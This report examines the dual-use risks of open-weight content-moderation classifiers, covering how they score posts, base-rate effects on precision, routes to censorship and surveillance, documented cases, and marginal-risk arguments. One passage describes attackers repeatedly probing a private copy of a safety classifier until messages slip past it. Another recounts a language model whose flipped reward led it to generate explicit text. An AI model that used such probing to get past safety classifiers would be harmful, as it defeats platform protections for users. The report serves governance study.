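# Dual-use risks of open content classifiers: adversarial robustness, misuse detection and governance assurance

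## What open content classifiers are and how they work

A content classifier is a model that checks whether a piece of content, such as a forum post, a private message or a chatbot's answer, falls under a rule. Online services use classifiers for trust and safety, the work of setting and enforcing rules on content and conduct. Since 2023, Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and several smaller companies have released classifiers with open weights, which means anyone can download the parameters and run the model on their own hardware.

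These releases let a volunteer-run forum filter abuse with a model it could not afford to train. They also give the same model to a government looking for dissent and to a spammer who wants to test messages against a private copy of the filter. A tool is dual-use when it serves both its protective purpose and a harmful one. How much this matters for classifiers depends a good deal on how they work.

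### The path of a post

Suppose someone posts a picture with a caption on a mid-sized social network. The network's software first computes a short code, called a hash, from the image and checks it against a list of hashes of known illegal or banned images. Perceptual hashes, such as Meta's PDQ, are similar for similar images, so a resized copy still matches. Hash matching takes little computation, but it finds only copies of images already on the list.

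A classifier gives each new piece of content a score, usually between 0 and 1. The operator, meaning whoever runs the classifier on other people's content, sets thresholds on that score. A platform might automatically delete anything above 0.95, send anything between 0.6 and 0.95 to a human reviewer and leave the rest alone. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of triage as typical of the larger platforms. An author can appeal a removal, and a person then reviews the post. Automation therefore removes some human work but mostly shifts it to handling appeals, explaining decisions and adjusting the rules.

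Chatbots follow a shorter version of the same path, with a classifier checking the user's prompt, the model's answer, or both. Filtering prompts stops a bad request before the chatbot responds, while filtering answers lets the chatbot first try to handle the request safely itself. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* reproduces results from Meta's internal tests of its Llama Guard 4 classifier, in which filtering prompts reduced violations more than filtering answers did, but also made the chatbot refuse more often.

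### Fixed taxonomies and written policies

Older classifiers, and many current ones, use a fixed taxonomy of harm categories, which the developer chose before training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the usual method, in which staff label thousands of examples under a written policy and the model infers a boundary from those examples. The policy text is not an input to the model, so changing the policy requires new labels and retraining.

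Llama Guard 4, which Meta released in April 2025, has 14 categories, from violent crimes (S1) to code interpreter abuse (S14). According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, it answers "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. Google's ShieldGemma covers six harm types. Its prompt contains the text to judge, one safety principle (for example, no hate speech) and the question whether the text violates that principle. *ShieldGemma* (2024) turns the model's preference between the words "Yes" and "No" into a probability. In its simplest form, with y and n for the model's raw scores for the two words, the calculation is

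score = exp(y) / (exp(y) + exp(n))

and the operator's threshold turns that score into a decision.

A policy-following classifier takes both a policy and the content to be classified as input. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in sizes of 20 and 120 billion parameters. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) tells operators to put their policy in the system message, which holds standing instructions, and the content in the user message. Zentropi's CoPE takes both in one prompt and outputs 1 if the content meets the policy's criteria for a violation and 0 if it does not.

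To illustrate the difference, suppose a post reads, "Old people are parasites and should lose the vote." A forum for retired people forbids posts that insult or demean anyone because of their age. A political debate board forbids only threats of violence and explicitly allows insults and proposals to change voting rights. The table shows the answer each design should return if it works as intended, not results from actual runs.

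| Classifier | Input | Retirement forum | Debate board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, default categories | The post | safe | safe |
| ShieldGemma | The post and Google's hate-speech principle | One probability | The same probability |
| CoPE | The post and the site's own policy | 1 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | The post and the site's own policy | 1, with the rule and a reason: "demeans older people for their age" | 0, with a reason: "hostile, but no threat of violence" |

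Llama Guard should pass the post on both sites because Meta's hate category lists race, religion, disability and several other characteristics, but not age. ShieldGemma's result is harder to predict because Google's taxonomy includes age under hate speech, but the one-sentence principle in the training prompt omits it. Either way, the retirement forum and the debate board get the same result, which is wrong for one of them.

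The two designs overlap. Meta's template lets an operator rewrite the category descriptions, so the retirement forum could add age to the hate category, though the model may not apply the change. ShieldGemma's prompt also states its rule in words. But Google trained ShieldGemma with a fixed definition for each harm type, and a model can do well in that kind of training by learning what hate speech tends to look like, while making little use of the written definition.

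### How CoPE learns to follow the policy

Chakrabarti and colleagues designed CoPE's training to prevent that shortcut, using a method they call contradictory example training. Each training item contains a policy, a post and a label. The same post appears many times under different policies, and its label changes with the policy.

This works because a model that ignores the policy has to give the same answer to a post under every policy. If the team has five hate-speech policies, from very permissive to very strict, and three of them forbid the post about old people, such a model can be right at most three times out of five. Only a model that uses the policy text can be right all five times. More generally, if a share p of the policies forbids a post, a model that ignores the policy can reach an accuracy of at most p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. This limit is 50% when the policies split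 evenly.

Nothing of this kind can be learned from a post that every policy forbids, because p is then 1. The method needs posts that some policies allow and others forbid, so the team picked subject areas with content that ranges from mild to extreme: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and incivility. In each area, the team wrote one policy of moderate strictness and four variants of different strictness. In some areas, it also made three to five small edits to each of those five policies, such as removing one protected group from a list, which gave roughly 15 to 25 policies for the same posts.

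All this depends on the policies being clear. If a policy only bans "offensive" posts, a model can get by on general ideas of what offends people. The team therefore tested its wording with a procedure it calls binocular labeling:

1. A person drafts a policy, and a language model rewrites it in different words with the same meaning.
2. An automated labelling tool built on GPT-4 labels the same posts under both versions.
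3. People review only the posts on which the two sets of labels differ, correct the labels and revise the passages that caused the confusion.
4. The team repeats the cycle until the two sets of labels agree closely, with an F1 score (explained below) above 0.9.

This saves a great deal of human labelling, but if the tool misreads both versions in the same way, the labels agree and nobody checks them. The threshold measures how consistently GPT-4 interprets a policy, which is probably close to, but not the same as, how clear the policy is to a human reader.

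The team then fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2, a general language model with 9 billion parameters, on the resulting triplets. In the paper's own tests, CoPE matched or beat the much larger GPT-4o. Mistral's Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter classifier for text and images released in summer 2026, uses a related method. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes pairing one piece of content with a question it should match ("Does this text describe physical violence?") and another about a neighbouring category that it should not. CoPE's training mostly varies how strict a rule is, while Shieldstral's mostly varies which category the rule covers.

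It is still hard to tell how well any of these models follows a policy that departs from ordinary expectations. The CoPE team tested on policies it had kept out of training, but the same people wrote them in the same format. Ponak, in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, points out that a model can do well on a safety benchmark because its built-in judgments happen to match the benchmark's rules, but fail when an operator's rules differ. Ponak also reports that Shieldstral does better with detailed policies than with terse ones. For images, *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested existing classifiers on 2,000 cases under 28 policy variants and found them brittle when the policy changed.

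### A single character against written reasoning

CoPE is fast because it answers with one character, so the model runs only once per post. Chakrabarti and colleagues report a response time below 200 milliseconds on a data-centre chip. At that speed, a social network can check posts before anyone else reads them.

The operator gets no reason for the label. A "1" on the post about old people does not show which clause of the policy applied, or whether the model misread the policy, so a reviewer handling an appeal has to judge the post afresh. The operator can use the probability behind the answer to send uncertain cases to people, but it measures the model's confidence and does not explain the decision. It also shifts between versions. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, the model card for the second generation of CoPE, warns that the new model is on average more confident than the old one, so operators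 have to set their thresholds again. Chakrabarti and colleagues list explanations as future work.

gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning before it gives a label, and the operator can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. The operator can also ask for a structured answer with the verdict, the number of the violated rule and a sentence or two of justification. That text is model output like any other and may not be a true account of what produced the verdict. Still, a reviewer can check it against the rule it cites, and a policy writer who finds the same misreading in twenty rationales knows which paragraph to fix.

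A reasoning model uses a lot of computing time, since it may write hundreds of words for every post. In areas such as self-harm and biology, OpenAI runs its internal version only on content that small classifiers have first picked out as relevant. Even so, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computing in some of OpenAI's launches. OpenAI concedes that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than a reasoning model on a given task.

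Newer designs fall between the two. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents a classifier whose reasoning can be set to off, on or automatic. In automatic mode, it writes reasoning only for the policies it predicts will be hard to apply. PolicyLM, a small model from the company Musubi, scores a post against several categories of an operator's policy in one pass and is fast enough for live chat.

### Precision, recall and base rates

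Classifiers make errors both by missing violations and by flagging permitted content. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes an early case of permitted content being flagged. In 1996, a profanity filter kept residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from signing up for AOL because the town's name contains a four-letter profanity.

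Recall is the share of actual violations that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are actual violations. F1 combines the two as a harmonic mean,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which is high only if both are high. The false positive rate is the share of permitted posts that the classifier wrongly flags.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common violations are. On a network with 1,000,000 posts a day, of which 1,000 break the rules, a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate correctly flags 900 posts. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 permitted posts, which is 9,990. Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged posts break the rules, so precision is about 8%.

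On a test set of 1,000 violations and 1,000 permitted posts, the same classifier makes 900 correct flags and 10 wrong ones. Its precision is 99% and its F1 is 0.94, compared with an F1 of 0.15 on the network's real traffic. Published scores tend to come from test sets closer to a balanced set than to real traffic. ShieldGemma's, for instance, had 4,500 examples, of which only 2,671 were benign. Such scores are useful for comparing models, but an operator can learn very little from them about how many wrong flags to expect.

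The example's 1% false positive rate is also optimistic. On Meta's in-house test set, Llama Guard 4 had a recall of 69% and a false positive rate of 11%. At those rates, the network would get 690 correct flags and about 110,000 wrong ones. Results on real traffic would probably be better, since test sets contain many borderline cases and most ordinary posts are not borderline.

This is the main reason for running classifiers in sequence. If a second classifier with the same error rates checked the 10,890 flagged posts, and its errors were independent of the first one's, it would keep 810 violations and about 100 permitted posts. Precision would rise from 8% to 89%, while recall would fall to 81%. In practice, two classifiers tend to misclassify the same posts, so the gain is smaller. Human reviewers are still needed at the end. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool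 and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that when the company fal tried out OpenAI's newest classifier for child sexual abuse material, its reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags.

### What "open" covers

People use "open" for several arrangements that give outsiders quite different powers.

Users of an open-weight model have their own copy of it. gpt-oss-safeguard, Shieldstral and the text version of CoPE-B have open weights under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, though CoPE's first version restricted how it could be used. The maintainer, who releases and updates the model, cannot see what users do with their copies or take them back. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* presents this permanence as a virtue, calling gpt-oss-safeguard part of a commons that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back".

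A gated download adds a step before the user gets the files. For example, users who want Meta's Llama Guard have to request access on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and accept Meta's licence. Once they have the weights, their copy works the same way as one from an ungated download.

Users of a hosted service send content to a model on the provider's machines and get results back, so the provider can log requests, limit them or cut off a user. Google's Content Safety API, which detects child sexual abuse material, is free but requires registration. One product can also combine these forms. Zentropi publishes the weights of CoPE-B's text version and also offers it as a hosted service, but only subscribers can use the version that handles images.

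The software around a classifier can be open source while the classifier itself is not public. ROOST's *Open by Design* argues that public code does not give attackers what they need to get round a platform's defences, because it exposes the routing and labelling machinery but none of the platform's own signals. This argument is plausible for code, but it does not apply to open weights, where the model that makes the decisions is public.

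ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a nonprofit that launched in early 2025 and is now central to this field. It maintains Osprey, a real-time rules engine used by Bluesky, Discord and Matrix, and Coop, a console for human review. Coop began as a startup's commercial product. ROOST bought the technology in July 2025, rebuilt it so that organisations could run it themselves, and released version 1.0 in June 2026 (ROOST, *Coop is now a Digital Public Good*, 2026). ROOST also runs the ROOST Model Community, which started alongside gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 and where developers and safety teams share open classifiers, test results and ready-written policies. CoPE-B joined in May 2026, Shieldstral that summer and PolicyLM in October. By Ponak's account, the vast majority of open-weight safety models released in 2026 follow the operator's policy, so fixed taxonomies are becoming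 less common among new releases, although Llama Guard and ShieldGemma remain available.

Some classifiers are not released with open weights. In November 2026 OpenAI released its classifier for child sexual abuse material as a free hosted service that connects to Coop, a console anyone can inspect and run. OpenAI decides who may use the classifier. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that organisations have to apply, and that approval requires a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports.

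## How a moderation tool can be turned to harm

Nobody screens the people who download gpt-oss-safeguard or CoPE, and some of them will want something other than a safer forum.

The term dual use comes from export control, where the European Union applies it to goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Few classifiers have an obvious military use, so Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *Thorny Roses*, sought a definition suited to natural language processing. In 2022 they surveyed researchers and practitioners about a draft that defined dual use as any task that someone can intentionally use for a harmful purpose besides its main one. The survey drew 256 participants, but only 48 completed it. Of the respondents, 56% agreed with the draft, but most found it too vague. They asked what "task" and "harmful" meant, and wanted the definition to consider who holds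 power.

The final version defines dual use as the malicious reuse of technology developed without harmful intent. It covers harm to any group, and to marginalised groups in particular. It excludes unintended harms and tools whose main purpose is harmful. In the survey, 77% of respondents called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but 46% thought about it often or always, and 32% took no steps to prevent misuse of their work. These figures are rough because the survey had so few respondents, nearly all of them in Europe and North America.

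The broader sense of dual use, which depends only on what a tool can do, suits classifiers better than the sense that requires malice. People who run a censorship system may believe they are keeping the peace, or may simply be obeying the law.

### Misuse and malfunction

Much of the harm classifiers do comes from bias and over-blocking, which are failures at their intended task rather than dual use. A hate-speech model may flag harmless posts in a minority dialect, and a nudity filter may block a breast-cancer support group.

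One way to tell failure from misuse is to imagine that the classifier stops making mistakes. The dialect speakers and the support group would no longer have a complaint, but people whose government uses the classifier to find critics would be worse off, because it would find all of them. Chakrabarti and colleagues acknowledge that the efficiency and accuracy of their own model, CoPE, could make existing censorship systems more effective.

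Misuse is hard to separate from model error when someone deliberately exploits a known fault. An operator who picks a classifier because it over-flags a particular minority is misusing it, even though a more accurate model would not serve that operator's purpose.

### Five routes to harm

There are at least five ways to turn a classifier to harm, and they benefit different people.

| Route | Who gains | What they need |
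|---|---|---|
| Applying a repressive policy | A government, or a company under its orders | A working classifier and a written policy |
| Scoring people for surveillance | Police, intelligence agencies, some employers | The same, plus a way to link posts to people |
| Rehearsing evasion on a private copy | Spammers, scammers and harassers, but also people avoiding a censor | The weights |
| Using the score in reverse, as a target | Someone who produces abuse or propaganda in bulk | The scores, and a separate model that generates content |
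| Recovering training data | Someone who wants private messages or illegal material | The weights or, with less success, the model's answers |

To apply a repressive policy with a policy-following classifier, an operator only has to write the policy. CoPE's training on contradictory policies makes this almost unavoidable, since Chakrabarti and colleagues write that whether a policy's answers were wise was "immaterial to the training process". A model that will enforce both a retirement forum's rules and a debate board's will probably also enforce a ban on criticising the mayor. However, the team tested CoPE only in US English and avoided policies that depend on whether a statement is true or what its author intended. A rule against "false rumours about the army" therefore falls outside what the model learned to apply.

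A classifier that is too inaccurate to moderate posts on its own can still be accurate enough to draw up a list of people, because surveillance adds up scores by author. Suppose the classifier in the earlier example, with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, checks 500 posts from each of two people. One never breaks the policy and gets about 5 flags, all wrong. The other criticises the government in 50 posts and gets about 50 flags, of which about 45 are right. Only 8% of flags across the network in that example were correct, far too few for automatic deletion, but ranking authors by number of flags would still put the critic near the top. This calculation assumes that errors fall at random. In practice they cluster, so a journalist who reports on protests, or someone who writes in a dialect the model handles badly, could end up on the same list.

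An attacker can rehearse evasion by changing a message until the classifier misses it but readers still understand it. This may take thousands of near-identical queries, which might alert the provider of a hosted service but which nobody else sees on a private copy. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) describes scam detection as an arms race driven by profit. The 43 trust and safety experts in the paper's workshops expected generative AI to help attackers outpace existing defences at first and to strengthen the defences later. Even with a private copy, an attacker may not know the operator's policy and thresholds. The same method can also do good, because critics of a government that censors with an open classifier can download the model and practise evading it.

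The best-known example of a score used in reverse was an accident. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., OpenAI, 2019) describes training a language model to write text that people would rate highly, using scores from a second model trained on human ratings. During one run, a code change flipped the sign of the score, so the language model learned to write text that people would rate lowest. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon produced only that, in fluent English. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after the run had finished.

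The episode shows that a score for recognising bad text also contains information about how to produce it. It is weaker evidence about content classifiers, because the scoring model in that run measured human preferences and the researchers already had a capable text generator and full control of its training. Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that CoPE cannot write abuse because it only returns a label. Someone would have to pair it with another model to produce abusive text.

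Recovering training data matters most when the data are secret or illegal to possess. Language models sometimes memorise passages from their training data, and an attacker may be able to extract them or at least confirm that the data included a particular message. For a classifier trained on users' reported messages, this could expose the people who reported the abuse as well as those who committed it. CoPE carries less of this risk because its sample posts came from public data repositories.

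### Censorship and surveillance on record

The CoPE paper has a section on its own dual-use risks, in which Chakrabarti and colleagues write that authoritarian governments already use machine learning to suppress information at key political moments, profile and exclude activists, and stifle political speech. They cite Freedom House, a US nonprofit that rates countries on political freedom, which found laws in at least 21 countries that require or encourage platforms to use machine learning to remove disfavoured political, social or religious speech. They also give the example of Roskomnadzor, Russia's communications regulator, which openly uses machine learning to find "unwanted" content, reportedly with high accuracy.

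Neither example involves an open classifier of the kind now available. The figure of 21 comes from Freedom House's 2023 survey, which covered 70 countries according to the Taipei Times (2023), so the share is 30%. It is a count of laws and does not show how many platforms complied by running a model, or which models they ran. The account of Roskomnadzor dates from 2021, and its report of "high accuracy" means little without the base rate.

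There is no newer count. Freedom House cut its survey to 38 countries for 2026, and *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the overview of that edition, reports that internet freedom fell for the sixteenth year in a row. Governments can silence people without classifying posts, and many of the worst cases involved much cruder methods. Iran cut most of its population off from the internet for about 88 days, and Russia repeatedly shut down mobile connections.

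The most detailed evidence on classifiers comes from China. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, draws on company documents, procurement records and more than 100 job advertisements for censors. The study found that Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell their censorship systems to smaller companies, which are legally required to police their own users. Baidu's Content Censoring Platform sorts text, images, audio and video by probability thresholds, much as other large platforms do, and can block an item, slow its spread or queue it for review. Clients can run the whole system on their own servers.

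Most of the differences are outside the classifier itself. The rules include political red lines, and users have no formal way to appeal. Repeat violators accumulate risk scores that trigger progressively stronger responses, which is a commercial version of the second route. Baidu also reports working with police on more than 100 criminal cases. Ryan and colleagues note that these tools focus on fraud and cybercrime, but political cases could be detected and referred to police in the same way. Baidu built the platform on its own Ernie models, so this is a comparable technique rather than misuse of an outside open classifier.

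These systems still depend on people to judge satire and coded speech, and their corrections go back into training. Employers advertise for recruits with "political acumen" and a feel for news, most often at 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840). Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the same division of labour and adds that decoding Chinese internet slang requires deep cultural familiarity. According to Ryan and colleagues, DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages too poorly for effective monitoring, so the Chinese state is paying for models that can do it.

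A leak in 2025 showed in more detail how such a model is instructed. The security researcher behind the NetAskari newsletter found an unsecured database on a Baidu server, and TechCrunch, in *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine*, counted 133,000 items in it, the latest from December 2024. The items included a business owner's complaint about corrupt police and an anecdote about how quickly power fades, built on the idiom "When the tree falls, the monkeys scatter". The accompanying prompt, described in China Media Project's *China's AI content dragnet* (2025), instructs a language model to act as a meticulous annotator and sort each article into one of 38 categories, with the military, social developments and current affairs as the highest priorities.

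The system was structured very much like a policy-following classifier, but it used a general language model, and nobody outside knows which one. It is also unclear who built the system. China Media Project leans towards Baidu but could not confirm it, and TechCrunch points out that all kinds of organisations store data on Baidu's servers.

The word "censorship" in TechCrunch's headline also goes somewhat beyond the prompt, which sorts articles by subject for "public opinion monitoring". China Media Project found that the prompt picked up material favourable to the government too, such as a bulletin about goodwill between Indian and Chinese soldiers. The labels could have been used to queue articles for removal, but they could equally have been used to prepare reports for officials or train a smaller classifier.

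The clearest link between open weights and surveillance comes from OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025). It describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, that wrote sales pitches for a tool called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. According to the pitches, the tool scanned X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms for discussion of Chinese politics, especially calls to attend human-rights demonstrations, and passed the results to Chinese authorities. One account asked ChatGPT to debug code for what appeared to be this tool. The model named most often in the code was Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight general language model from Meta. OpenAI could not verify the pitches or tell whether anyone had deployed the code.

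Chakrabarti and colleagues compared CoPE with Llama 3.1 8B, which is not a content classifier, and their results give a rough idea of what a specialised model might add. On their test of uncivil speech, Llama detected 96% of the violations, but only 33% of its flags were correct. CoPE detected 87%, and 93% of its flags were correct. If the gap were similar for political posts, an analyst using CoPE would waste far less time on false positives. Whether it would be similar is very uncertain, because the test used the CoPE team's own English-language policies and data.

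Later reports from AI companies describe similar misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) describes a campaign by Chinese law enforcement against critics at home and abroad, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own machines. CyberScoop names the open-weight model DeepSeek as one of them. These were also general models, and the excerpts of status reports that OpenAI saw concern influence operations more than classification. One tactic was abusive reporting, in which people file complaints to get a critic's posts removed. This turns a moderation system against its users without any access to the model. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists surveillance as one of seven kinds of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but the misused model was Claude, which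 Anthropic hosts.

None of these cases involves a released content classifier, but that isn't very reassuring, because AI companies see only what happens on their own servers. OpenAI learned of the Llama-based code only because somebody used ChatGPT to debug it, and a more careful operator would have left no trace there.

### Where the definition is hard to apply

A platform might use an open classifier to enforce a repressive law that a parliament properly passed. Kaffee and colleagues' definition covers violence but not sanction, by which they mean harm that those in power regard as justified, such as a government's penalty for breaking a rule. Read literally, it excludes the platform, which is carrying out a sanction without malice. It would also exclude most of the cases behind the figure of 21 countries, which counts legal mandates.

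This seems like the wrong result, because a person who loses a post or goes to prison is harmed just as much when the order is lawful. Dropping the test of malice includes these cases, but someone then has to judge which laws are repressive instead of checking whether the order was lawful. International human rights law offers one standard, under which a restriction on speech must be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim.

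Even a law with a reasonable aim can push platforms towards harm. In February 2026 India required prominent labels on AI-generated content, which Vesteinsson calls a positive step. The same rules cut the time platforms have to remove anything the authorities flag from 36 hours to three. Vesteinsson warns that this leaves too little time for careful evaluation and forces platforms to err on the side of removal. A platform in that position would have every reason to let a classifier decide, simply to avoid a penalty, even if it had no wish to silence anyone.

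In a smaller case in 2023, a school district in Mason City, Iowa, used ChatGPT to help decide which library books to remove. A new state law required schools to remove library books that describe sex acts, and officials said they could not read every book in time. They listed often-challenged titles and asked ChatGPT whether each one contained such a description. Unlike a content classifier, which analyzes the text it is given, ChatGPT answered from what it had learned about the titles, without access to the books themselves.

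Patel (2023), in *Using AI to Comply With Book Bans Makes Those Laws More Dangerous*, objected that tools like ChatGPT sweep too broadly and so add to the threat to free speech. This objection mixes two harms. The first is over-blocking, as when ChatGPT wrongly reports a sex scene, and a more accurate model would fix it. The second is thorough enforcement, since even a perfect model would quickly remove every book the law forbids. Readers who object to the law itself would then lose the practical protection they had when nobody had time to enforce it fully.

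In the last case, two operators run the same weights with the same policy. The retirement forum hides the earlier post calling old people parasites, which its policy forbids, and the author can complain to a volunteer moderator or go elsewhere. A ministry could copy the forum's policy word for word, run the same version of CoPE, and then fine the author or tell the author's employer. CoPE returns a 1 in both cases, and neither the model nor the policy determines the penalty.

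An inspector could not tell the two operators apart from the weights, the policy, or even a perfect record of the classifier's decisions. The inspector would need to know what happened to people after a flag, and that information is in the operator's other systems, if anyone records it at all. Chakrabarti and colleagues make a related point when they argue that CoPE's distinctive risk is enforcing harmful policies across large populations, whereas a chatbot's harm more often comes from individual conversations.

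### The dispute over "censorship"

Governments disagree about what counts as legitimate moderation and what counts as censorship. Ryan and colleagues report that China's Communist Party does not call its censors' work censorship, preferring the term "public-opinion management". In the United States, the federal government has applied the word "censorship" to people who work against hate speech and disinformation.

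In *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Columbia described how the State Department came to restrict visas over censorship. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials responsible for censoring protected expression in the United States. The internal memorandum behind the policy gave examples of such censorship, including fining platforms and threatening people with arrest for their activity on those platforms. The State Department first used the policy in July 2025 to revoke the visas of a Brazilian Supreme Court justice and several colleagues.

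By December the targets included people who held no office. Consular officers received an internal cable with orders to search the work histories of applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies commonly use to hire foreign workers, for involvement in fact-checking, content moderation or trust and safety. If they found any, they were to pursue a finding that the applicant was ineligible. Later that month Rubio barred five people from the United States. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had warned X's owner, Elon Musk, of penalties under European law. The other four worked for nonprofits. They included Imran Ahmed, whose organisation documents hate and disinformation on platforms, and Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, who work for a German group that helps targets of online abuse get it removed.

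The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, sued. It told the court that some noncitizen members had narrowed their research or stopped speaking in public, and that it had paused its in-person events in the United States. On July 14, 2026, the court suspended the policy. It wrote that "one person's content moderation, in the end, is another's censorship," and found that the policy probably violated the First Amendment by burdening speech and association based on viewpoint.

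The court did not have to decide whose use of the word is right, but it drew a distinction that also applies to classifiers. As the law blog internetcases summarises the ruling, the policy is legitimate at its core, where it concerns foreign officials who wield sovereign power, but it went wrong by reaching private researchers and advocates because they favoured moderation. On this view, the test is whether someone can use state power to compel removal. Some cases remain hard, such as a platform that deletes posts because a regulator might fine it. The ruling is also preliminary, and the Knight Institute's case page, *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, lists a motion to clarify the order as pending.

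A licence that simply forbade "censorship" would be subject to this dispute. It could rule out the ordinary moderation that the classifier's makers had in mind under the State Department's interpretation, but would permit Baidu's platform under the Communist Party's.

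## Whether open release adds to the danger

The fact that someone can misuse a classifier does not settle whether its developer should release it. A censor who downloads CoPE may already have something just as good, and a forum that never gets CoPE loses protection. The case against releasing a classifier's weights therefore needs four premises:

1. The classifier helps a wrongdoer.
2. The wrongdoer has no equally good substitute.
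3. The added harm outweighs the protection that other people gain.
4. Withholding the weights would prevent the harm.

All four have to be true of the same classifier and the same kind of misuse.

A released content classifier could plausibly help with censorship or surveillance. CoPE applies whatever policy the operator writes, and in the one test that compared them, it made far fewer false flags than Llama 3.1 8B, the model named in the code for the Qianyue surveillance tool. The main objection is that this shows only what a classifier could do, since no known case of censorship or surveillance involves a released one.

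### Marginal risk

The question of substitutes has a standard name in US policy, marginal risk. In 2023 President Biden ordered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, to study the risks and benefits of open weights. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) defines marginal risk as the additional risk that open weights introduce compared with closed models or other technologies. In its simplest form,

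marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

and the marginal benefit is the same difference for protection.

NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. It had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It had to exceed the risk from smaller AI models and from other technology, such as search engines. It also had to come from future releases and add to the risk from open models already available.

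The agency was concerned about large general models that might help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, not content classifiers. It would have placed the first version of CoPE, which has 9 billion parameters, among the smaller models in the baseline. But the comparison can be applied to any kind of release.

NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to establish that restrictions were warranted or to rule them out for the future, and it recommended that the government monitor the risks. It also saw a problem with its own method, because researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify a restriction may arrive only after release. NTIA also warned against using marginal risk to justify distributing an unsafe model just because equally unsafe ones exist.

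### What CoPE-B adds

CoPE-B is a good worked example because Zentropi published its scores alongside those of Gemma 4, the general-purpose Google model that CoPE-B is based on. The scores are averages over seven harm categories on Zentropi's own test.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Can users run it themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoPE-B (text version) | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.81 | Yes |
| CoPE-A (first version) | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.80 | Yes |
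| GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.78 | No |
| Gemma 4 (26B) | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.76 | Yes |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.52 | Yes |

CoPE-B's F1 score is five points higher than Gemma's. Both models find 90% of the violations, so the gain comes from precision. For every correct flag, Gemma makes about 0.49 wrong ones (0.33 / 0.67) and CoPE-B about 0.35 (0.26 / 0.74), or 29% fewer. These ratios are rough because they are based on averages across different categories.

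If Gemma makes the 9,990 wrong flags in the earlier example of a network with 1,000,000 posts a day, CoPE-B would make about 7,100. If a person needs a minute to check each flag, CoPE-B would save about 48 hours of work a day, or six eight-hour shifts. At the wages in the Chinese job advertisements that Ryan and colleagues collected, six censors cost roughly $2,500 to $5,000 a month in total, which is very little for a government. A forum with 1,000 posts a day would get about 7 wrong flags instead of 10, which would save its volunteers three minutes a day.

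CoPE-B is no cheaper than Gemma and no easier to run locally. It fits on one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and answers in a single pass, but so does Gemma, which has the same architecture. Low cost and local running matter more in a comparison with GPT-5.4, which runs only on a provider's machines. A censor using GPT-5.4 would pay for every post and risk exposure through the provider, which is how the Qianyue tool came to light. A forum using it would have to send its members' messages to another company. Both can already avoid these problems by using Gemma.

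A rich censor could also buy a complete censorship system from Baidu or Tencent, and a state with its own engineers could train a classifier from Gemma using the CoPE team's published method. A volunteer forum, a school district or a small-town police force can't do that. The marginal risk of CoPE-B therefore comes mostly from small operators, who are also the people it was meant to help.

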